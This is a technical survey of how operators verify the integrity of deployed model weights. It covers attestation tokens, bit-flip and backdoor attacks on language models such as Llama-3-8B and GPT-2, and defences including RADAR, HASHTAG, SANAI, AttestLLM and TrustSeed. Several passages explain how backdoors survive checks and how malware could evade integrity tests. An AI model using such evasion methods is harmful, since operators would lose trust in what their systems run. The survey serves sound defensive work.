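Authenticated encryption both hides a file and detects changes to it. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key, and the encryption also produces a short tag that depends on the key and all the encrypted data. When the device decrypts the file, it recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the tags differ.

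Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) recommend authenticated encryption for model weights in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*. The document is a draft for public review (version 0.9.6) from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and two companies. They argue that hashing weights at start-up would take too long, since the files can exceed 100 GB, and that authenticated encryption gives equivalent assurance without the delay. At 0.5 GB per second, hashing 100 GB would take more than three minutes.

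But the processor still has to go through every byte to compute the tag. If the operator already encrypts the model to prevent theft, the device has to decrypt it anyway, so skipping a separate hash saves time. If the model is not secret, the operator would be adding decryption to avoid hashing. Whether decryption or hashing is faster depends on the chip, and the draft gives no measurements.

The assurance is also not quite equivalent, because anyone who has the key can encrypt a backdoored model and produce a valid tag for it. In the draft's design, a key server controls access to the key. That is reasonable protection for a well-protected TEE, but it would be inadequate for an ordinary app whose owner can inspect its memory.

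The draft also says that the device should record "the resulting digest" as evidence, but an authentication tag is not a hash. With AES-GCM, a very common scheme, someone who knows the key can construct two different files with the same tag. An operator who wants the evidence to include a hash of the loaded weights has to have the device compute one, which brings back the delay.

### MITRE's other controls for AI

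The weights are one of seven items in the draft's list of AI controls. Spina and colleagues fit these items into the ordinary layers of evidence instead of creating a separate layer for AI.

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Weights | Integrity check during decryption |
| Provenance | Publisher's signature on a manifest of weights, tokenizer and configuration |
| Safety filters | Hash of the system prompts, filter rules and policies, taken at loading |
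| Outside sources | Signed list of the databases and documents that the model may consult |
| Use of those sources | Record of connections to anything not on the list |
| Inference process | System calls and network connections, compared with an expected profile |
| Drift in the model's outputs | No format yet |

A hash of the weights would not detect changes to the safety filters, which have their own control. Spina and colleagues advise developers to keep the filter rules in separate files that IMA can hash. If the rules are part of the program code, only the hash of the whole software image covers them, so a mismatch would not show whether the filter or something else had changed.

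The draft allows operators to report signals of drift, a gradual change in a model's outputs, from external monitoring tools, but it leaves their format to a later revision. It requires a minimum version for firmware, but none of its seven controls requires one for the model. An operator following the draft would therefore have to keep old models off the list of approved software.

The framework covers software that runs inside TEEs in the cloud, at the edge or on an organisation's own premises. It could apply to a gateway that collects images from many cameras and runs a model in a protected virtual machine. It does not cover an ordinary phone app, whose model runs under the main operating system.

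### Separate tokens for the device and the model

*Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025), by researchers at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes a way to attest models on microcontrollers. The method uses Entity Attestation Tokens, which are signed messages in a standard format. Each token contains claims, each with a label and a value.

The device produces two tokens. The first describes the platform, including the device's identity, security state and software components. The device signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The second describes the model, including its version, source and hash and, if the verifier requests it, a description of every layer. The device signs this one with a key from the device's manufacturer or another party. The tokens are separate because chip makers usually supply the code for the first one and do not intend anyone to modify it.

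The model token contains a hash of the platform token and a fresh challenge from the verifier. Without the hash, an attacker could combine the platform token from an uncompromised device with the model token from another device.

The team built a prototype on an STM32H573 chip with 2 megabytes of flash storage, using small models that listen for unusual machine sounds. Its measurements were:

| Quantity | Result |
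|---|---|
| Both tokens, without the layer descriptions | 1,084 bytes |
| Model token with layer descriptions, text labels | 9,468 bytes |
| The same with numeric labels | 4,218 bytes |
| Time to generate both tokens, shortest case | 27.8 milliseconds |
| Longest case | Up to six times the time of one inference |

The team assumed that one inference takes 15 to 20 milliseconds, based on results from a different board, so the longest case would take roughly 90 to 120 milliseconds. This would interrupt a device that analyses sound continuously, but not often, because attestation is infrequent.

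The 27.8 milliseconds applies when the device reports a hash that the manufacturer stored in advance, rather than hashing the model when the verifier asks. The check therefore relies on secure boot to detect a changed model. Hashing the model on request gives more current evidence but takes longer. Quantised models took 31% less time to hash on average.

Another weakness is that the model and the program that runs it are outside the TEE. The prototype hashes the model in 12-kilobyte pieces through memory shared with the TEE, so an attacker who took over the program could probably supply pieces of a stored copy of the approved model while running a different one. The paper's security analysis covers attacks on the messages between device and verifier, but does not consider this attack.

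The layer descriptions are for a server that has never seen the exact weights, for example when devices train a shared model and each has slightly different weights. A verifier that already has the model's hash on its list doesn't need them.

### Why one model has many digests

In practice, an operator that releases one model may have to approve dozens of hashes for it, rather than the single hash used in the exchange with the warehouse camera.

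Quantisation is one reason a developer has to sign more than one file for the same model. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions are different files with unrelated hashes, and each needs its own signature. Sharif's Internet-Draft (an individual proposal, not a standard) includes signatures for both full-precision and quantised weights.

Compilation also complicates measurement. Accelerators often need the model compiled for the specific chip, and the compiled file can change with the compiler version. Some devices compile the model themselves the first time they use it, so the operator never has the compiled file to hash. In that case, the practical choice is to measure the original file and the compiler, and to trust the compiler's output.

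Adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task, multiply the number of valid files again. An operator with three model versions in service, two quantisation levels and five chip types has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 valid files. If the operator merges one of four adapters into each file, there are 120 possibilities. If devices instead store and measure the adapters separately, the list might shrink to 30 models and 4 adapters, but the verifier also needs a rule about which adapter may go with which model.

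Identical weights can produce different digests. A file's fs-verity digest differs from its ordinary hash, so the operator has to register the right kind. Devices that encrypt their storage with different keys also store different bytes for the same file, so fs-verity computes its digest from the decrypted data.

#### Proving where a digest came from

A long list of hashes is hard to audit, since nothing about a hash indicates which model it belongs to. Chantasantitam and colleagues offer a partial solution with property attestation, which proves a relationship between files. For a quantised or fine-tuned model, the relationship is

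M′ = Opt(M, tokenizer, settings, [adapter, data]),

where M is the original model, M′ the new one and Opt the method, and the items in square brackets are optional. The system runs the method inside a protected virtual machine with an attested graphics processor. It hashes the inputs as they enter the protected memory, hashes the output, and has the hardware sign all the hashes together. A verifier that already trusts M can then accept the hash of M′ without receiving either model.

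In tests with an Intel server and an NVIDIA H100, the system increased the time to quantise the 15 GB model from 774 to 813 seconds, or about 5%. Fine-tuning took at most 2.3% longer. These are data-centre machines, and the system does not attest phones or cameras. An operator could use it before release to document how each reference value was produced, and then use ordinary attestation on the devices.

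The proof covers the procedure, not the quality of the result. If quantisation activated the hidden backdoor, the system would still accurately certify that the dangerous model came from the approved one. An operator could reduce this risk by also using the system's proof of evaluation, which ties a test score to the hash of a particular model. The score would show how the quantised model performed on the chosen test, but a test without the trigger would still miss the backdoor.

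#### Models that learn on the device

Fine-tuning on the device is the hardest case. If a phone adjusts its model to its owner's voice, the new weights exist only on that phone, so nobody can supply a reference value for them in advance. The operator can still attest the base model and the training program, but not the trained weights.

When devices train a shared model, they send their updated weights to a server. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* proposes that the server hash the weights it receives and compare the result with the hash in the device's model token. A match shows that the device attested these weights, but the device could have trained them on false data. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system by Rattanavipanon and Nunes for microcontrollers with TrustZone, which lets a verifier confirm that the device used its data correctly and computed the update as agreed.

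## Checking the weights while they are in memory

When the warehouse camera starts, its loader checks the model file and the runtime copies the weights into working memory, where they may stay for months. Neither IMA nor fs-verity checks that copy, so the file can have the approved hash while the camera runs different weights.

### How the weights can change

Software with enough privilege can write to the memory of any ordinary program. Malware that controls the kernel could change one weight or replace all of them, and the file in storage would stay the same.

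Hardware faults can change weights without any software writing to them. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and very frequent access to one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, may let a program without special privileges change memory that belongs to another program. Lasers, power supply disturbances and natural faults can also flip bits. Integrity checks raise the same alarms for natural faults as for attacks.

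The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. Models on devices often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127. If a weight is 5, flipping its lowest bit gives 4, but flipping its highest bit gives −123.

### What a few flips can do

Flipping a few bits can ruin a model if they are the right ones. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two older language models. Three flips reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 50% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. A single flip in GPT-2 Medium increased its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 37.7 to about 7 × 10⁴⁴. The tests did not measure how hard it is to cause these flips in a real device.

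Larger models are vulnerable too. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, repeated two published attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. They scored it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%. AttentionBreaker cut the score from 71% to 27% with ten bit flips. SilentStriker (2025) cut it from 70% to 37% with 160 flips, but the model still wrote fluent text, so its wrong answers could go unnoticed for much longer than gibberish would. SilentStriker had much less effect on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell only from 78.5% to 76%.

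Most of these attacks require knowledge of the model's weights. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. When they could place the flips freely, they reduced ten models, including four language models, to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. They also carried out the attack on a real PC, where the median run reduced each of the four language models to chance accuracy. They did not test the attack on a phone or a camera.

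Their results also show that a check has to cover the few small sets of numbers that quantised models keep at higher precision, such as the biases that a layer adds to its outputs. In the six models that were not language models (five for images and one for speech), flipping one bit in a typical set of biases disturbed the output 65 to 12,000 times as much as flipping one in a typical set of 8-bit weights. A check of only the 8-bit weights would cover more than 90% of these models' stored bits but miss the most sensitive ones.

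Backdoors change far more of the model. Alsharkawy and colleagues put one into GPT-2 XL by modifying 2% of its weights. The backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

### Hashing all the weights, or a sample

The most direct defence is to hash the weights again while the model is in use. Runtimes often rearrange weights to suit the accelerator, so this hash may differ from the file's. In that case, the device has to record a new reference hash immediately after a verified load.

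Hashing all the weights of a small model takes little time. The server tests of file hashing ran at 0.5 GB per second, and at that speed a 5 MB detector takes 10 milliseconds. A processor a quarter as fast would need 40 milliseconds, so a camera could easily run the check every few minutes.

Large models take much longer to hash. Alsharkawy and colleagues compared hashing a whole model with their own method, which runs the model once and checks its outputs. On a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices, hashing was 11.6 times slower than their method for RoBERTa and 30 times slower for GPT-2 XL.

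To save time, a device can hash only some blocks, chosen at random. Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of the blocks. One random block is unaltered with probability 1 − f, and k independent random blocks are all unaltered with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For P to reach 95%, k has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f). A 1 GiB model has 262,144 blocks of 4 KiB, which gives these numbers:

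| Altered blocks | Random blocks needed for 95% detection | Data to hash |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 785,000 | 3.0 GiB |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 117 MiB |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11.7 MiB |
| 2% | 149 | 0.6 MiB |

In practice, a device would spread the work over many rounds. If each round reads a random 1% of the blocks, it has a 1% chance of reading a single altered block. After r rounds the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99ʳ, which passes 95% at round 299. With one round every ten minutes, this takes about two days, and the device hashes almost three times the model's size in data.

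Random sampling is thus a poor way to find a single flipped bit. A device that divides the model into 100 parts and checks each part once reads only a third as much data and is certain to find a change that lasts for the whole cycle. The device should check the parts in an unpredictable order, because malware could otherwise restore the correct weights just before each check.

Alsharkawy and colleagues conclude that partial hashing is ineffective for language models. This is correct for bit flips but too pessimistic for their own backdoor. The backdoor changes 2% of the weights, which occupy at least 2% of the blocks, and more if they are scattered, so hashing 149 random blocks would detect it at least 95% of the time.

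### RADAR: a checksum for the highest bits

A faster check can focus on the bit flips that do the most damage. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) found in *RADAR* that an attack always flipped the highest bit of a weight in ResNet-20, a small image model, and did so in 91% of cases in the larger ResNet-18. They therefore designed a checksum for the highest bits.

RADAR divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and keeps two bits of the result:

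S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Flipping the highest bit of one weight changes M by 128, so S_B changes. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, so S_A changes. But if one weight goes up by 128 and another goes down by 128, M stays the same and the check fails to detect either flip.

To make this hard to exploit, RADAR uses a secret key, or mask, that determines which weights it subtracts instead of adding. Take a group with the weights 12, −7, 30 and 5, and a mask that subtracts the −7:

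| State of the group | Plain sum | S_A, S_B | Masked sum | S_A, S_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 0, 0 | 54 | 0, 0 |
| 5 becomes −123 | −88 | 1, 1 | −74 | 1, 1 |
| 5 becomes −123 and −7 becomes 121 | 40 | 0, 0 | −202 | 1, 0 |

The plain checksum misses the double flip in the last row, but the masked one detects it. With masking, other pairs of flips cancel out, but an attacker without the key does not know which. RADAR also interleaves the weights, building each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so flips that are close together usually fall into different groups.

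The device computes the two bits as the weights travel from main memory to the processor, and compares these bits with a copy in on-chip memory. If they differ, it sets the whole group of weights to zero. This crude repair works fairly well because most weights are close to zero, and the harm comes from the one very large wrong value.

In tests on ResNet-18, ten bit flips reduced accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten flips on average. Zeroing the affected groups restored accuracy to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.33% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives the recovered accuracy as above 69%, which these results do not support. With groups of 512, the stored bits took up 5.6 KB and the check added 1.83% to the running time in a simulation.

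RADAR is weaker against flips of lower bits. On ResNet-20, about 30 flips of the second-highest bit did as much damage as ten flips of the highest. Li and colleagues propose a third checksum bit for this case. They also assume that the attacker cannot corrupt the kernel or the on-chip memory. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker who can reach the stored checksum needs only one additional flip to defeat the scheme.

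### HASHTAG: hashes of the most sensitive layers

Another way to save time is to check fewer weights more strictly. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, rank a model's layers by how much damage a flip in them could do. They give each weight p the score

(p × ∂L/∂p)²,

where L is the model's error and ∂L/∂p is how quickly the error changes as p changes. The score estimates the effect of reversing the weight's sign. A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores, and HASHTAG hashes all the weights in the top few layers.

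The hash is only 8 bits long. It uses a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order, and it processes the weights x₁, x₂ and so on in turn:

hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ),

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Since T never gives the same output for two different inputs, a change to one weight always changes the final hash. If an attacker changes several weights, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with a probability of about 1 in 256. An attacker who changed several weights in each of two hashed layers would have to be lucky twice, which happens about once in 65,536 attempts.

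An attacker who could compute such a short hash could work out which extra change to the weights would restore its old value, so HASHTAG hashes the weights in a secret order.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested six image models and attacked each one 50 times. HASHTAG detected every attack by hashing one to five layers, with no false positives. It needed at most 1.3 KB of storage and 1.8 milliseconds per check on a small NVIDIA board. The hardest case was MobileNetV2, a compact model designed for phones, where an average of three bit flips was enough to ruin the model. Hashing three of its 53 layers detected 96.2% of attacks, and hashing five detected all of them.

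These figures apply to attackers who want to do as much damage as possible with few bit flips, and who therefore target the sensitive layers. Someone planting a backdoor has other priorities, and Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that this attacker can change the weights that HASHTAG does not hash. They describe HASHTAG as hashing individual vulnerable weights, when it hashes entire layers, but their objection still holds because 48 of the 53 layers in MobileNetV2 would be open to a backdoor.

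An operator could close this gap by hashing every layer. At 257 bytes per layer, MobileNetV2 would need less than 14 KB, though each check would take longer. Hashing every layer would still not detect an attack like DeepPayload, which adds a new branch to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The device also has to check the model's structure to detect this kind of attack.

### SANAI: repairing the weights

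After an alarm from HASHTAG, the device has to reload the model. Error-correcting codes can avoid this by storing extra bits, called parity, from which the device can recover the original data, but they normally need more memory. Velčický and colleagues, for example, use a code that forces an attacker to flip up to 12.4 times as many bits, but the weights then take up at least 50% more memory.

SANAI needs no extra memory because it hides the parity in the weights themselves. It relies on two facts: some layers tolerate errors much better than others, and the low bits of a weight matter much less than the high ones. In the version for language models, it works as follows:

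1. The developer finds the layers in which errors do the most harm.
2. A secret key sorts the weights of these layers into groups of 12, so that neighbouring weights usually end up in different groups.
3. For each group, the code takes the four highest bits of every weight (48 bits in total) and computes 88 parity bits.
4. The key determines how to write the parity into the low bits of weights in the more robust layers.
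5. When the device reads the weights, it uses the key to recover the parity and corrects up to 12 wrong bits per group.

Each group has 12 weights and the code corrects 12 errors, so SANAI can repair the protected layers even if an attacker flips the sign bit of every weight in them. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it exactly reversed more than a million bit flips. It also raised the model's MMLU score from 37% after the SilentStriker attack back to 70%.

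Sorting weights into groups by key greatly improves error correction. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 bits in a ResNet-18 model protected by a weaker code that corrects four errors per group. When each group consisted of neighbouring weights, 22 groups had too many errors to correct, and accuracy was 10.1%. When the key scattered the weights, the same flips put at most three errors into any group, and accuracy was 94.9%.

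The parity has to fit into the unprotected layers, so SANAI usually cannot protect a whole model. By the paper's formula, the limit is about 48% of the weights if the code covers the three highest bits, and about 41% if it covers four. In one test on a ResNet-18 for a harder image task, SANAI corrected every protected group, but accuracy was still 1.5% because the flips had also damaged the unprotected 90% of the model. Compact models, which are common on cameras and phones, also did badly, with accuracies of 64% and 10% after 500 flips even with the stronger code.

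Rahaman and colleagues claim in their abstract that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of bits are wrong, for both language and image models. Their detailed results for language models are worse. With 6% of bits wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. They attribute part of this loss to parity that they had to store inside the damaged layers. An attacker who flips a few chosen bits causes far fewer errors, so the result matters more for faulty hardware than for tampering.

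SANAI may also miss a backdoor. The hidden parity survives ordinary fine-tuning, which helps operators update the model. But an attacker could also fine-tune the model to insert a backdoor through many small changes, mostly in bits that the code does not cover. The paper reports that SANAI largely stops targeted bit flips, but it does not test this kind of backdoor.

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a hardware version that checks weights on their way to the accelerator. It would increase the accelerator's area by 0.41% and cause no delay. It only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software.

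### What a surviving watermark proves

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model and can later read with a secret key. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses a watermark for attestation. A TEE reads the watermark and lets the model run only if the watermark matches the device's signature. This is meant to protect the device maker's intellectual property by preventing people from running unauthorised models on its hardware. DeepAttest was built for models with millions of weights and for Intel's SGX, a TEE that phones do not have.

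*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models with up to 15 billion weights on Arm chips. Before release, the developer adjusts each layer slightly so that its response to certain secret inputs encodes a pattern of about 20 bits. After every 100 tokens (pieces of text) that the model generates, the TEE copies a few randomly chosen layers, runs the secret inputs through them and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device stops the model.

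AttestLLM's checks increased the time per token by 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 62 times less overhead than the best earlier work. They were comparing it with running the entire model inside the TEE, which made the model several times slower. They did not compare AttestLLM with DeepAttest, because the two run on different hardware.

Since AttestLLM samples layers, the earlier argument about sampling applies here as well. If a model has m layers, the attacker alters t of them and the TEE checks k, the chance of missing all the altered layers in one round is

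C(m − t, k) ÷ C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers and four checked per round, an attacker who alters four layers escapes one round with a probability of 61%, but escapes ten rounds with a probability of only 0.7%. The paper reports this case. If the attacker alters only one layer, the same formula gives 89% for one round and 31% for ten.

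This calculation assumes that altering a layer always damages its watermark. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning Llama3-8B on other data. When they changed four layers, those four failed the check, and when they changed all 32, all 32 failed. The watermark therefore detects fine-tuning of this extent, as well as replacement by another model.

A model with an intact watermark may still have been modified. The check reads about 20 bits from a layer with many millions of weights, so a huge number of different weight settings produce the same bits. A small change to the layer would change a cryptographic hash, but it may leave all of these bits the same. A backdoor could be especially hard to detect with this check, because the secret inputs are unlikely to contain its trigger. The paper does not test single bit flips or backdoors with triggers.

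DeepAttest has a related weakness. Alsharkawy and colleagues note that only some of the weights hold its watermark, so an attacker could change the others. A surviving watermark is therefore good evidence that the model comes from an authorised one, but weak evidence that it is unchanged.

In AttestLLM's second defence, a hypervisor (a layer of software below the operating system) monitors the memory that holds the model and blocks execution if anything modifies it. This could detect small changes made by software, but probably not changes caused by a hardware fault, because no program writes to the memory in that case. The defence also depends on the operating system to report correctly which memory belongs to the model. Zhang and colleagues assume the operating system is trustworthy, so AttestLLM does not cover malware that controls the kernel.

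### Choosing a method

RADAR, HASHTAG and SANAI can run without a TEE because they are designed to detect hardware faults. Malware that controls the kernel could switch any of them off or give them a clean copy of the weights to check. To withstand such malware, the checking program has to run in a TEE, which also needs a reliable way to find the memory the model is really using. The device should include the result in its signed evidence, because the operator cannot rely on an alarm that malware can suppress.

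| Method | Changes it detects | Main gap | Reported or estimated cost | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of all weights | Any change to the weights | Changes between checks | About 2 seconds per GiB at 0.5 GB/s | Needed against kernel malware |
| Hash of random blocks | Changes to many blocks | A few flips | 149 blocks for a 2% change | Needed against kernel malware |
| RADAR | Most flips of the highest bit | Flips of lower bits | 1.8% to 5.3% more time | Not used; needs safe on-chip memory |
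| HASHTAG | Nearly all changes in the hashed layers | All other layers | Up to 1.8 ms per check | Not used; needs secret hashes and order |
| SANAI | Flips of high bits in protected layers, which it repairs | Other layers and low bits | No extra memory | Not used; needs a secret key |
| DeepAttest | Unauthorised models | Weights without a watermark | "Medium", according to Alsharkawy and colleagues | Required |
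| AttestLLM | Other models and extensive fine-tuning | Small changes that preserve the watermark | 8% to 9% more time per token | Required, with a trusted operating system |

Hashing all the weights and biases from inside a TEE is the best choice for the warehouse camera, whose model is only a few megabytes. It detects both single bit flips and backdoors, and sampling would save little time on such a small model. For a language model of several gigabytes, the operator could run a fast check such as HASHTAG at every inference and hash the whole model in parts over a longer period.

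## Checking the model by its outputs

Hashes, checksums and watermarks all require a program that reads the right part of memory. An operator can avoid this requirement by testing what the model does. The server sends the warehouse camera a test image and compares the camera's answer with the known correct output. This test covers more than the weights, because the answer also depends on the model's structure and the runtime. If a patched runtime has loaded a different model, the approved weights may still have the right hash, but some of the answers will probably be wrong.

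### Why ordinary images miss a backdoor

Ordinary test images, such as photographs of intruders and of empty corridors, show whether a model has become much worse. They are poor at revealing a backdoor. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, give the example of a face recognition model that names everyone correctly unless they wear a particular pair of glasses, in which case it always answers "A. J. Buckley". If f is the original model, f′ the altered one, x an ordinary image and Δ the trigger, then ideally for the attacker

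f′(x) = f(x), but f′(x + Δ) ≠ f(x + Δ).

The operator does not know Δ, so it cannot include the glasses in its tests.

Real backdoors usually change the model's answers on some ordinary images too. If the tampering changes the answer on a fraction q of them, n random images detect it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for hashing random blocks. In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the shorter 2019 version of their work, He, Zhang and Lee report that 21 ordinary photographs detected the face recognition backdoor 99% of the time. This implies that q was about 20%, so the backdoor was rather crude. If q were 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of detection.

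For DeepPayload, q can be zero, because the backdoored model returns exactly the original answer unless a test image happens to activate its trigger network.

### Choosing inputs that react to the weights

To detect altered weights, He and colleagues construct inputs for which a small change in the weights causes a large change in the output. They call these inputs sensitive samples. For example, if a model has a single weight, y = w · x, and an attacker changes w from 2 to 2.1, the output rises from 2 to 2.1 for x = 1 and from 20 to 21 for x = 10, so the change is easier to notice with the larger input.

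In a real network, f(W, x) is the output for the input x with the weights W. If an attacker changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the output changes by roughly

(∂f/∂W) · Δw.

The operator does not know Δw in advance, so it looks for an input that makes the derivatives as large as possible overall:

maximise ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖² over x, with x ∈ [p, q]ᵐ and ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε.

The first expression is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. The first condition keeps each of the m pixel values in the valid range, such as 0 to 255. The second keeps the image within a distance ε of an ordinary image v₀, so that an attacker does not recognise it as a test. The search starts from v₀ and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the sum. On a server with one graphics card, each sample took 3.2 seconds on average.

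One sample is often not enough. The derivative for a weight is proportional to the output of the neuron that feeds it, and many neurons output 0 for a given image. A small change to a weight fed by such a neuron has no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate 500 candidates and pick a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. At each step, they take the candidate that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

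They tested the method on four kinds of tampering and counted an attack as detected if the model's top answer changed for at least one sample. The percentages below are the shares of attacks that went undetected.

| Tampering | 1 sample | 3 samples | 8 samples | Ordinary images needed to miss only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 21 |
| Stop signs misread as anything else | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 83 |
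| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 77 |
| Compressed model | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% | 126 |

More detailed answers make backdoors easier to detect. When the face recogniser also returned its probabilities to two decimal places, a single sample detected every backdoor. The results for the compressed model are less certain, because another table in the paper lists eight samples as the number needed for a 1% miss rate, not 0.04%.

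The samples maximise sensitivity only to the weights in the last layer. He and colleagues justify this by saying that all existing attacks modified that layer. That assumption was reasonable in 2019 but is a poor one for bit flips, which can occur in any layer. They also claim that false positives are impossible because a model always gives the same output for the same input, but outputs can differ when the verifier and the device have different hardware.

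### Fixed questions and stored answers

*AID* (2021) uses similar inputs, called edge-points, and needs only the model's top answer. Alsharkawy and colleagues explain that these inputs lie near a decision boundary, where a small change to the weights can alter the model's answer. *AID* reports that at most four edge-points detected eight kinds of tampering, with no false positives.

An attacker who learns a fixed set of four questions can store the right answers and return them regardless of the model's output. When He and colleagues tested an attacker who retrained the altered model on sensitive samples, they found that the retraining made the tampering easier to detect. But they assumed that the attacker's samples differed from the operator's.

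*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by generating test samples quickly enough to use each one only once. It checks models that run on the servers of a cloud provider that may be dishonest. A generator network makes small, natural-looking changes to training images until they surround the decision boundary. A set of samples takes about one second to produce, compared with 300 seconds for earlier methods, so a trusted server can maintain a large pool. The user sends about seven samples and treats the model as altered if any answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues report 100% detection.

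Using each test only once prevents an attacker from replaying stored answers, but an attacker who keeps an intact copy of the model can still use it to answer the tests and use the altered model for everything else. PublicCheck counters this by making tests look like normal queries. That is harder on a camera, because normal images come from the lens and test images come from the server, so malware that controls the operating system could tell them apart without examining the images themselves.

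### TrustSeed, step by step

TrustSeed, the system by Alsharkawy and colleagues that needs only one run of the model, makes the question depend on a secret as well as on the input. The device temporarily changes its own weights before answering, so the ordinary model's answers are no use to an attacker. One round works as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random token and a random seed. It sends the token to the device and the seed to the device's TEE over an encrypted channel.
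2. The TEE uses the seed to select some of the model's weights and change them slightly.
3. The device runs the changed model once on the token.
4. The TEE takes the output of the last hidden layer and the model's final probabilities, hashes them together, signs the hash and sends it back.
5. The verifier makes the same changes to its own intact copy, runs it on the same token and compares the hashes.
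6. The TEE uses the seed again to undo the changes, and the device goes back to normal use.

The changes in step 2 are added to the existing weights. Suppose a weight should be 5, but an attacker has changed it to −123. If the TEE adds 3, the verifier's copy has 8 and the device has −120, so the difference remains. If the TEE instead wrote 8 into both, it would erase the evidence of the attack.

Alsharkawy and colleagues found that changing about 700 weights was enough to make the output hard to predict. At that point, roughly 30% of the output bits differed from those of the unchanged model, compared with 50% for completely unrelated outputs. Changing more weights barely changed that share. Since even a small language model has at least 512 values in its last hidden layer, guessing them all is infeasible.

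However, an attacker with an intact copy of the model does not have to guess. The TEE has little memory, so the changed weights probably sit in ordinary memory during step 3. Malware could find them by comparing the running model with the intact copy, then make the same changes to the copy. Alsharkawy and colleagues respond that this would take long enough for the verifier to notice, but they report no measurements of the delay. Running a model on one token requires reading nearly all its weights, and the comparison requires reading two models. The extra delay might therefore be only a few times the normal response time, which is hard to distinguish from a slow network.

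#### Speed

According to the abstract, the method is up to 127 times as fast as hashing the whole model, a figure measured with GPT-2 XL on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. The speedup was smaller on two edge boards. It was at most 30 times on the Jetson AGX Orin and fell to 7 times for GPT-2 Medium on the Jetson Orin Nano, which is still useful for a large model. The difference arises because a powerful graphics card speeds up running the model far more than it speeds up hashing.

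#### Detection of single flips

TrustSeed detected every attack the team carried out: two kinds of backdoor, including the one that changes 2% of the weights, and bit flips chosen to do as much damage as possible. It was less reliable with random flips. The team flipped the highest bit of randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, running 1,000 trials for each number of flips. TrustSeed detected a single flip in about 70% of trials and reached 100% only with seven flips, which does not support the abstract's claim that it reliably detects "even single-bit alterations".

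These numbers are consistent with each other. If each flip independently has a 30% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all seven go unnoticed is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%. Flips of lower bits are presumably harder to detect.

The paper does not explain the missed flips, but a likely cause is that the input is a single token. A language model uses some of its weights to calculate what share of attention each token in the input gets. A single token always gets 100%, so changing these weights usually has no effect. RoBERTa also stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, but uses only the lists for tokens in the input. Further rounds with new tokens would gradually cover the vocabulary, but they would still miss flips in the attention weights unless the verifier also sent longer inputs.

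A bit flip that TrustSeed misses is often harmless, because a flip that ruins the model tends to show up in the output for almost any input. Passing TrustSeed's check is therefore better evidence that the model still works normally than that every bit is correct. An operator who needs to verify the exact weights should hash them.

### The same model with different results

TrustSeed compares hashes, so the device and the verifier have to compute the same numbers, down to the last bit. Alsharkawy and colleagues assume they will, because the mathematics of running a model is deterministic. But computers round after each step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

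Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and the next addition again gives 1.00. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Each layer of a network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and libraries add them in different orders. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that rounding errors are larger in 16-bit formats than in the 32-bit format.

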